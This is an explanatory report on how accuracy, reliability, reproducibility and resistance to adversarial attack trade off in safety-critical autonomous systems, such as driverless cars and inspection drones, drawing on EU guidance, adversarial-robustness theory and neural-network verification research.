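# Trade-offs among accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and resilience to attack in safety-critical autonomous systems

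## What accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and resilience mean in a moving machine

A safety-critical autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person approving each step, where a mistake can injure or kill. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include inspection drones, aircraft, underwater vehicles and walking robots. Regulators and engineers expect these machines to be accurate, reliable, reproducible in their behaviour and resilient to attack, and to have a fall-back plan for when something fails. But a design choice that improves one of these properties often worsens another.

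The grouping of these properties comes from European policy. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of independent experts the European Commission set up in 2018, presented seven non-binding requirements for trustworthy AI. The second requirement in the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), technical robustness and safety, has four headings: resilience to attack and security; fall-back plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds an emerging consensus across organisations and jurisdictions on a set of principles that also includes robustness.

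The High-Level Expert Group on AI later turned the guidelines into a questionnaire for developers, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and moved fall-back plans from the safety heading to the reliability heading. Neither heading quite fits, because a fall-back has to cope with errors "of whatever origin", in the questionnaire's words, including those caused by an attacker as well as those caused by a worn-out part.

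The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, then applied the list to road vehicles. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) condensed the questions on technical robustness and safety into 22 criteria, seven on attack and security and five under each of the other headings. They rated how soon each criterion matters for driving and reviewed the research behind it. Some areas were far more mature than others. Standard tests of emergency braking were already designed to give repeatable results, but research on how a driverless car should reach a safe state after a failure was, in their judgement, still very limited.

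### Four properties on the road

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct on the inputs it normally receives. A traffic-light classifier that identifies the colour correctly in 998 of 1,000 ordinary images is 99.8 per cent accurate. The expert group's glossary gives much the same definition. Elsewhere, the list includes a warning that accuracy may be the wrong measure for some applications and that developers should also count false positives and false negatives.

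Reliability is the probability that a system works without a specified failure for a given time or distance under stated conditions. An example is the probability that a robotaxi covers 10,000 km of dry city streets without running a red light. That probability changes if the streets are snowy. The High-Level Expert Group on AI used a looser definition, in which a reliable system behaves as expected even on inputs it was not trained or tested on. This is closer to what passengers want, but nobody could measure it as written because it does not specify a failure, a time or distance, or conditions.

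High accuracy does not guarantee reliability. The 99.8 per cent classifier may misclassify the same badly placed traffic light every morning. A car that passes that light every day would then be unreliable, whatever the classifier's average accuracy over 1,000 images.

Reproducibility means getting the same behaviour again under the same conditions, including when another team or laboratory runs the test. Suppose engineers drive a car at 40 km/h towards a dummy pedestrian and record where it starts to brake. They repeat the run the next day, and a second laboratory repeats it with another car of the same model. The closer the braking points lie, the more reproducible the behaviour. (A car that hits the dummy every time is perfectly reproducible.)

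Resilience to attack is the ability to keep operating safely, or to fail safely, when someone deliberately interferes. If a vandal puts stickers on a stop sign, a resilient car might still stop because its map also contains the sign, or slow down because the camera and map disagree. Fault tolerance, by contrast, is the ability to keep operating when a component breaks. A spare camera is good protection against breakage because two cameras rarely break at the same time by chance, but an attacker can choose when to interfere and may well find a trick that works on both.

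Fernández Llorca and Gómez sorted accuracy measures into three levels: the whole vehicle, the separate parts of its software, and the pass marks of certification tests. For the whole vehicle, they counted failures per kilometre, accidents per kilometre and the number of times a human had to intervene, which are measures of reliability by the definitions above. The difference matters when a developer reports a high "accuracy", because the figure could be based on the percentage of images the software classified correctly or on the vehicle's rate of failures per kilometre.

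### The chain from sensor to brake

The autonomy stack is the sequence of functions that turns sensor readings into movement. It usually begins with localization. Satellite positioning gives a rough location, which narrows the search to one part of a detailed map. The software then matches camera and laser readings against that part to find the car's heading and its position to within a few centimetres. Scene understanding finds the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians nearby and predicts where they will move. Path planning computes a trajectory and a speed that fit the route, the traffic rules and those predictions. Control turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking, and keeps correcting deviations from it. Fernández Llorca and Gómez add a fifth layer, interaction with passengers and with people outside the car.

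Errors travel down this chain. If scene understanding detects a pedestrian who is not there, planning may correctly compute an emergency stop and control may carry it out perfectly, but the car will still have stopped in traffic for no reason. An assessor can examine each layer separately or the vehicle as a whole. The two authors chose the whole vehicle because this was more feasible and better suited to covering all the criteria, though they conceded that assessing each layer would capture more detail. They also noted a growing use of end-to-end methods, in which one learned model replaces several layers and leaves fewer intermediate results to check. End-to-end systems have since appeared on a UN working group's agenda, which is listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

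A figure for accuracy or reliability means little without the operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A shuttle's domain may be one mapped district, in daylight without heavy rain, at speeds below 40 km/h. SAE International, an engineering standards body, also uses the domain in defining its levels of driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2 the system assists and the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, within a limited domain, and at Level 5 the domain has no limit. Fernández Llorca and Gómez doubt that Level 5 makes sense, since some limit will always exist. They also point out that the levels describe features, not whole cars. An automatic parking function, for example, may be Level 4 by day and only Level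 3 at night.

A system's fall-back is what it does when it fails or leaves its domain. The fall-back aims at a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. SAE's definition does not specify how low the remaining risk must be, and the right answer depends on the place. Stopping in lane may be acceptable on a quiet street at night but very dangerous just past a bend on a motorway. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite a UN document for the point that nobody can set an absolute "minimum" outside a highly defined scenario.

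The newer wording fits that objection. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a UN body adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and that they take effect in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs records a late amendment to the draft that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", a more modest aim because a risk can be mitigated without being minimised.

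### Deadlines, and why stopping is hard

Much of the vocabulary of accuracy comes from software that sorts images or documents. Such software can usually take longer to answer, and someone can correct its mistakes later. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second, so it travels about seven metres further if a correct answer arrives half a second late. A swerve or a collision also cannot be undone. A slower, more careful computation may therefore be more accurate on recorded data but less safe on the road.

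Switching off a moving machine can also be dangerous. The expert group asks developers whether they have provided a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely. Many programs can be aborted safely by simply stopping them. But cutting the power to a car in the fast lane, an aircraft in flight or a robot halfway through a step can cause an accident. Aborting safely in these cases takes time and requires working sensors and control.

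*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) presents eleven case studies from a workshop of specialists, including one of a drone for inspecting underground mines. The drone has no satellite positioning underground and may lose its radio signal. It would fall if it shut down, and its battery would run out if it hovered. Its designers therefore concentrated on a fall-back in which the drone retraces its path and lands, without flying too close to the walls or hitting equipment. In the worst case, a collision could start a fire or cause an explosion. Because the fall-back also relies on autonomous flight, it too can be inaccurate or fail.

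### Where to set a detector

The simplest conflict occurs within a single component. A pedestrian detector gives each candidate object a score, and the software treats the object as a pedestrian if the score exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds (true positives divided by true positives plus misses). Precision is the share of its alarms that are real (true positives divided by true positives plus false alarms). Lowering the threshold lets the detector find more pedestrians but also causes more false alarms.

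Fernández Llorca and Gómez compare two thresholds for the same pedestrian detector. With a high threshold, false alarms are very rare, but the detector misses a considerable share of pedestrians, and the car may hit some of them. With a low threshold, the detector finds nearly every pedestrian, but the emergency brake often comes on for nothing, which passengers dislike, and the car behind may run into the back. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other; reducing both requires a better detector or more information. Fernández Llorca and Gómez call the choice a policy decision as well as a technical one, because it involves weighing collisions with pedestrians against false activations that put other people at risk.

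Suppose a car's software makes 10 decisions a second, and each decision on an empty road has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a false alarm that brakes the car. The software is correct 99.999 per cent of the time, but it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so the expected number of false stops is 36,000 × 0.00001 = 0.36 an hour. A taxi on a ten-hour shift would brake for no reason three or four times.

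Precision is even worse, because real emergencies are rare. If one arises every 100 hours and the detector catches it, those 100 hours contain one justified stop and 36 false ones. Precision is then 1 in 37, or under 3 per cent, even though the detector classifies almost every image correctly.

One remedy is to brake only after two consecutive detections. If errors in successive frames are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 1 in 10 billion, and false stops fall to one in about 278,000 hours, or some 32 years of continuous driving. But waiting for the second detection delays braking by at least 0.1 seconds, or 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. If a car braking at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, would have stopped just short of a pedestrian, starting to brake 1.4 metres later means it hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h.

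The delay is also longer for pedestrians who are hard to detect. If the detector finds a person in 90 per cent of frames, the average wait grows from 1.1 frames for one detection to 2.3 for two in a row. At 50 per cent, perhaps for someone in dark clothes at night, it grows from two frames to six. The vehicle travels 5.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds those four extra frames take.

All of this assumes that an error in one frame doesn't affect the chance of an error in the next, which is seldom true. Images a tenth of a second apart contain the same shadow, the same low sun, or the same life-sized figure on the side of a bus. If a false alarm in one frame recurs in the next with probability c, confirmed false stops happen 0.36 × c times an hour. With c at one half, that is 0.18 an hour, or about one every five and a half hours. The two-frame rule then halves the number of false stops instead of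 nearly eliminating them, and the car still incurs the full delay. The detector is also more likely than average to miss a person in one frame if it missed them in the frame before.

A second sensor of a different kind helps more than another frame from the same camera, as long as the same thing doesn't disturb both sensors. A deliberate attack is close to the worst case for relying on repeated frames, because an attacker wants an altered sign to cause the same error in frame after frame.

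### Properties that pull against each other

The threshold is only one of the conflicts:

- A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians and brakes for nothing more often.
- Adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs while it learns, can make the model harder to attack and less accurate on ordinary images.
- A security patch closes a hole and changes the very system whose safety record had been accumulating.
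- Runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor can take control away from a complex driving program, prevents some accidents and interrupts some journeys that would have ended well.
- A radio link lets people at a distance help a stranded vehicle, and gives an intruder a way in.
- A tightly controlled test is easy to repeat and leaves out much of what real road users do.
- Software that keeps learning on the road may become more accurate, but yesterday's test no longer describes today's car.

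In their work for the Joint Research Centre, Fernández Llorca and Gómez hold that a vehicle must not learn while in operation. They accept learning between releases, but note that a substantial change may require new tests. The Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) repeats this point for policymakers.

Not every pair of properties has to conflict. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, evaluated more than 500 image models on recognising animal species, classifying cancers in medical images and identifying land use from satellites. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research of the same design, reports that five measures of reliability were mostly independent, so improving one did not necessarily improve the rest. Two techniques did raise all five: adapting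 a model that had already learned from a large general dataset, and combining several models. A developer who tests one property has therefore learned little about the others, but some improvements on one measure don't worsen the rest. These results only suggest what might hold for driving, because none of the three tasks involved a deadline or a moving machine.

### Proving, estimating and arguing

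People who say that a system "has" one of these properties may mean any of three different things. One is that they have proved it. A proof starts from a model of the system and its surroundings and shows that the property always holds within that model. Engineers might prove that a car never hits the vehicle ahead if its distance sensor is accurate to 10 centimetres and its brakes deliver a stated force. The proof covers every case that meets these assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, but it doesn't apply on an icy road where the brakes deliver less force.

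An estimate comes from observation. If a test fleet records 360 false stops in 1,000 hours, the rate is 0.36 an hour, and the true rate is probably between about 0.32 and 0.40 if the stops are independent. Calculating this doesn't require a theory of why the detector fails. But the estimate is specific to the software version, roads and weather of those 1,000 hours, and this method is weak for failures so rare that the fleet has seen none. It is also a poor guide to performance under attack, because an attacker doesn't choose situations at random from normal traffic.

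In another case study that Farrell and colleagues describe, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps debris in space. They verified the system with Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and monitored it as it ran. Experiments on a physical rig then exposed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

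Developers have to argue that a system is safe when neither a proof nor a measurement covers the whole claim. They explain why the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, attach the proofs and estimates that support each step, and defend the judgements that connect them. Engineers call the result a safety case. The new UN rules require this kind of reasoning because manufacturers must show that a driving system poses "no unreasonable risk", as UN News (2026) reports, and which risks are reasonable cannot be determined from a theorem or failure rate alone.

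## What mathematics shows about accuracy and resistance to attack

The conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack has received more mathematical study than the others listed above. Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers, programs that assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes such as "stop sign" or "cat". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, often with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers therefore report both standard accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary test images, and robust accuracy, which is the share of images the classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit.

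The limit usually applies to each pixel separately. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the range. Many of the experiments below use this limit on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

An early sign that accuracy and resistance to attack conflict came from comparing existing classifiers. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 of them, all trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. On its fitted curve for pixel-by-pixel changes, the alteration an attacker needs is about two-thirds smaller at 80 per cent accuracy than at 60 per cent. Ruling out a design that is both accurate and hard to fool would take a theorem, because the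 comparison covered only 18 designs.

### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a classification task simple enough to analyse completely. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at a small value η when the label is +1 and at −η when it is −1.

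Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each feature alone predicts the label correctly only 51 per cent of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

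An attacker who can move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can push each weak feature towards the wrong label. This moves the centre of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The same push only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has both a standard and a robust accuracy of 95 per cent.

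Tsipras and colleagues proved that no mixture of the two can reach 99 per cent on both standard and robust accuracy. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p).

To prove this, let u be the classifier's error rate on ordinary examples whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on ordinary examples whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall error rate is pu + (1 − p)v, which by assumption is no more than δ. Now suppose the attacker flips the weak features. With probability p the strong feature is right, so the classifier receives a correct strong feature together with weak features that point to the opposite label. This input has the same distribution as an ordinary example of the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier mislabels such ordinary examples with probability v, and the label it gives them in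 error is the correct one for the attacked example. It therefore classifies the attacked example correctly with probability v. By the same reasoning, it is correct with probability u when the strong feature is wrong, so its accuracy under this attack is pv + (1 − p)u.

Because p is at least one half, robust accuracy can be highest within the error allowance when the classifier makes all its errors where the strong feature is wrong. Then u = 0 and v = δ/(1 − p), so robust accuracy is at most pδ/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, v is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19 per cent.

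| Standard accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

Beyond 95 per cent, each extra point of standard accuracy lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data doesn't raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier that uses the exact probabilities. The limit holds only if the attacker is strong enough to reverse every weak feature and p is less than 1. If p were 1, the strong feature would always be right, and a classifier could use it alone without losing either kind of accuracy.

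### Training against an attacker

The standard defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average loss L, a number that measures how far its answers are from the correct labels. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem instead:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(x′, y; θ) over all x′ within ε of x ]

Here x is a training image, y its label and ε the attacker's limit. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. In practice, the training program starts from a slightly randomised copy of the image. It computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, takes a small step in that direction and trims any change larger than ε. It repeats this perhaps ten times, then updates the network to do better on the altered image. With ten attack steps, each round of training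 takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

Adversarial training does as well as any method can on the invented task. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a common type of linear classifier, ordinary training ends with standard accuracy above 99 per cent and robust accuracy below 1 per cent, while adversarial training ends with p on both. The pattern is similar but less stark on real images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 92.2 per cent of clean images correctly, but none of the attacked ones at a limit of 8/255. The adversarially trained network classified 79.6 per cent of clean images and 41.9 per cent of attacked ones correctly. With a weaker attacker, limited to 2/255, the figures for adversarial training were 89.6 and 69.9 per cent. On handwritten digits, an easier task, training against a mild attack did not reduce standard accuracy.

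Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, found a way to control the exchange. They split the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right, but which are close enough to the boundary where its answer changes for a permitted alteration to push them across. Every failure under attack is one or the other, so the equation always holds. The equation alone doesn't imply a conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack, since a classifier might in principle have neither kind of error.

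Their example of a conflict between accuracy and robustness is a line divided into strips of width ε, labelled alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100 per cent because an attacker who can move a point by ε can always move it into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50 per cent, and its robust error is also 50 per cent because an attacker cannot change its answer.

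Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × the maximum of L(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x

The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary images. The second penalises any difference between the network's output f(x) on the original image and its output f(x′) on the altered one. It makes no use of the correct label, which is why a network that always gave the same answer would do perfectly on it. The weight 1/λ sets the balance. On CIFAR-10, with a fairly small network, Zhang and colleagues measured the following:

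| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced standard accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points of robust accuracy and reduced standard accuracy by another 5. Choosing the weight is much like setting a pedestrian detector's threshold, and developers have the same reason in both cases to want a better trade-off curve instead of a different point on the existing one.

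### Is the trade-off inherent?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that accuracy and robustness could in principle both reach 100 per cent. Suppose that any two images from different classes differ by at least 2r in some pixel, and that an attacker may change each pixel by less than r. An attacked image of a cat is then less than r from the original and more than r from any image of another class. A classifier that assigns every input to the nearest class is therefore right on every image, attacked or not.

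They then measured the distances between images from different classes. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differs by 0.212, while the usual attack limit is 0.031. In all four datasets they examined, the classes were separated by more than twice the attack limit after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images. The invented task of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this gap. It draws its data from bell curves, which extend without limit, so the two classes overlap, and the bound applies only to an attacker strong enough to shift one class's average to the other's.

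This is a good reply to the claim that benchmark images force the conflict, but it is less useful to someone who has to build a classifier. Using the nearest-class rule requires knowing where all cats lie, including those nobody has photographed, whereas the gaps were measured between images in a finite collection. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this, and in their experiments resistance to attack carried over poorly to new images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 93 per cent of attacked training images correctly but only 44 per cent of attacked test images. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images in several cases. On a collection of house numbers, one TRADES network improved from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent on clean images and from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent on attacked ones.

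The failure to generalise suggests a shortage of data, and Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed how a shortage could produce the trade-off even where a perfect solution exists. In one of their examples, the true function is a staircase, and the learner fits the smoothest curve through a few points on it. That curve is nearly a straight line, which is roughly right everywhere. Slightly shifted copies of each point are then added, all with correct values, so the curve has to be flat near each one. To do this, even the smoothest curve must bend sharply between the flat places, and it swings so far from the staircase where data are sparse that the overall fit is worse than before the correct data were added.

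In their remedy, robust self-training, an ordinary network first guesses labels for a large collection of unlabelled images, and adversarial training then uses these images together with the originally labelled ones. They proved that this removes the trade-off for an idealised linear problem with unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, self-training with 500,000 extra images reduced the trade-off, raising standard accuracy from 87.3 to 91.8 per cent and robust accuracy from 45.8 to 58.5 per cent compared with adversarial training alone. But an ordinary network given the same extra images reached 96.4 per cent standard accuracy, still 4.6 points higher.

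Findings on the effect of more training data appear to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could help standard accuracy when training images were few and hurt it when there were many, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues found that the harm shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Both could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a separate analysis by Min and colleagues in which, as data increases, the accuracy gap first widens and then closes if the attacker is weak, but never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer.

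In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how far scale alone could improve robust accuracy. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated CIFAR-10 images and fitted formulas that predict performance from network size, data quantity and data quality. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 93.7 per cent standard accuracy and 73.7 per cent robust accuracy. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, no matter how much computing power is used. They estimated that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

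They also looked into why it levels off. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network, and were often fooled too. The team judged 727 of these images invalid because the attack had erased the original object or made it look like another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5 per cent. Three colleagues are a very small panel, and the calculation assumed that people would get all the other images right. Still, part of the supposed gap between networks and people evidently comes from test images whose labels were no longer correct after the attack.

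Over these years both accuracies improved together:

| Work | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training | 79.6% | 41.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, TRADES with a larger network | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, TRADES with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, large-scale training | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks and attacks vary from row to row, so the exact differences mean little, but the trend is clear. Ordinary networks had by then reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so robust training still reduced accuracy on clean images.

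*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack persists with unlimited data for one family of tasks, though this does not settle the question in practice. Each class in these tasks is a bell-shaped cloud of points. When the features vary independently, the best rule for clean inputs weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, while the best rule under attack divides the mean by the variance plus a number τ that grows with the attacker's strength.

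Suppose that one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The best rule for clean inputs gives them weights of 1 and 10, which makes the two count equally, because the second feature's mean and standard deviation are both a tenth of the first's. With τ = 1, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, and the classifier relies almost entirely on the large feature, which is harder to manipulate. No single classifier can follow both rules in this case, but the rules agree when the variances are equal.

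The clouds in Kumano's proof overlap, as do the classes in the earlier bound, so the proof does not contradict the argument from separated classes. The experiments on real photographs used two-class tasks with kinds of object that were absent from the network's training data. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0 per cent and raised robust accuracy from 27.6 to 52.8 per cent. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs, while robust accuracy rose by nearly 39 points.

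Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason why robustness is hard to learn. They sampled images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including ones that look like noise to a person, and estimated in how many independent directions these images vary. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. They estimated that real pictures of one class vary in about 10 directions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060. A set that fills nearly all the available directions passes close to almost every picture, so a small change to almost any dog picture can make the network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, but even the best remained far from the figure for real pictures. This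 is a correlation supported by a simplified geometric model, and it doesn't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy.

The trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack is a theorem only for classes that overlap, given the attacker's strength, although training methods have continued to show some trade-off for well-separated classes too. It is an open question which case applies on the road. A pedestrian 10 metres away is probably well separated from a litter bin. At 100 metres in rain, when each is blurred and only a few pixels high, the classes may well overlap, and the theorem would then apply to any classifier that has only the camera image.

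### Attack tests and proofs

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because an attack that nobody has invented yet might succeed where the known ones failed. A recent experiment shows how large the difference could be. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread out the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and filled the gaps with constant values. Clean accuracy rose from 90.5 to 95.6 per cent, while robust accuracy against a strong suite of attacks fell from 0.01 per cent to zero. When they reset the inserted pixels to their original constants after the attack, robust accuracy rose to 86 per cent.

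That would beat every network in the table above. But the attacker in this test did not know about the reset and spent most of the effort on pixels that the defender then restored. An attacker who knew about it would alter only the real pixels, and the original network, which had only real pixels, failed on practically every attacked image. Bai and colleagues present the reset as a way to locate the weakness and do not claim that it is an unbeatable defence.

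Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that no attack within the limit can succeed. The user specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output, for example "for every image within 8/255 of this one, the score for 'stop sign' is the highest". The verifier then returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time.

The difficulty comes from the network's neurons, which in most of these networks compute max(0, z). They pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. For any fixed pattern of which neurons pass on their input and which output zero, the network is a linear formula and is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

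Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and calculates bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. For example, a toy network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and output the sum of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the calculation puts the output between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never both positive. The calculated bound is therefore too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. Splitting the input range at zero solves this, because one unit is always 0 on each half and the output is at most 1. Modern verifiers combine tighter versions of these bounds with systematic splitting.

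Constraint solving treats the whole network as a list of equations and inequalities and searches for an input that violates the property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced such a solver in *Reluplex* (2017) and tried it on ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version of ACAS Xu relied on a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and engineers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in about three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

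One property was that the network never selects "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and approaching fast. The solver proved properties like this for every combination of values in the stated ranges, which no number of test flights could do. It found counterexamples to some other properties.

Verifiers have since become much faster. At the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The winner, as in every year since 2021, was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting. Problems in these competitions have ranged from ACAS Xu to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. However, a network with many parameters is not necessarily hard to verify. Verification is harder when many units could be either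 on or off, and allowing only very small changes to an image leaves few such units. A proof about a large network may therefore cover only a tiny set of images.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this again reduces its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues list a 2018 network, trained for provable robustness, that correctly classified only 27 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images and 24 per cent under attack. Later methods do better, but they still give up clean accuracy for the robustness guarantee.

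### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for networks too large for these tools. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the version in general use in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Instead of classifying an image once, the program adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. Let q₁ be the share of noisy copies that get the winning class and q₂ the share that get the runner-up. No alteration smaller than the radius R can change the answer, where

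R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

and Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the area to its left. The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A small alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap and the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, a shift of size s reduces the winner's share from q₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − s/σ) and raises the runner-up's in the same way. The radius R is the shift at which the two shares could meet. With σ = 0.25, q₁ = 0.99 and q₂ = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. With the same σ and a vote of 80 to 20, R is only 0.21.

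On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images as both correct and safe against alterations of size 0.5. The noise again reduced accuracy. The smoothed classifier got 67 per cent of clean images right with σ = 0.25 and 44 per cent with σ = 1, which allows certification against larger alterations.

The guarantee also has practical limits. The program can only estimate the shares by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1 per cent in these experiments. The experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per image. At that rate, a car that makes ten decisions a second would have to run its network a million times a second to certify every decision from a single camera. The car could use fewer copies and drive without certificates, but the random votes would then make its behaviour harder to reproduce in repeated tests.

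### From single answers to a whole encounter

The results so far concern a single input and the network's answer to it. A collision results from a sequence of decisions, each of which moves the vehicle and so changes what it senses next. Closed-loop reachability analysis is meant to cover the whole sequence. It starts with a set of possible states, such as all positions and speeds within some range, and calculates every command the network could issue from that set. It then uses a model of the vehicle's motion to find every state that could follow, and repeats the process. If none of these sets includes a collision, the system is safe within the model.

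The sets tend to grow. If a car knows its gap to the vehicle ahead to within 1 metre and their relative speed to within 0.5 metres per second, then after ten seconds without a new measurement it knows the gap only to within 6 metres. Analysts also have to enclose complicated sets in simpler shapes to keep the calculation manageable, and the added margin builds up with each step. Eventually the set may include a collision that could never happen. To counter this, analysts split the starting set into smaller pieces, which takes more computing time.

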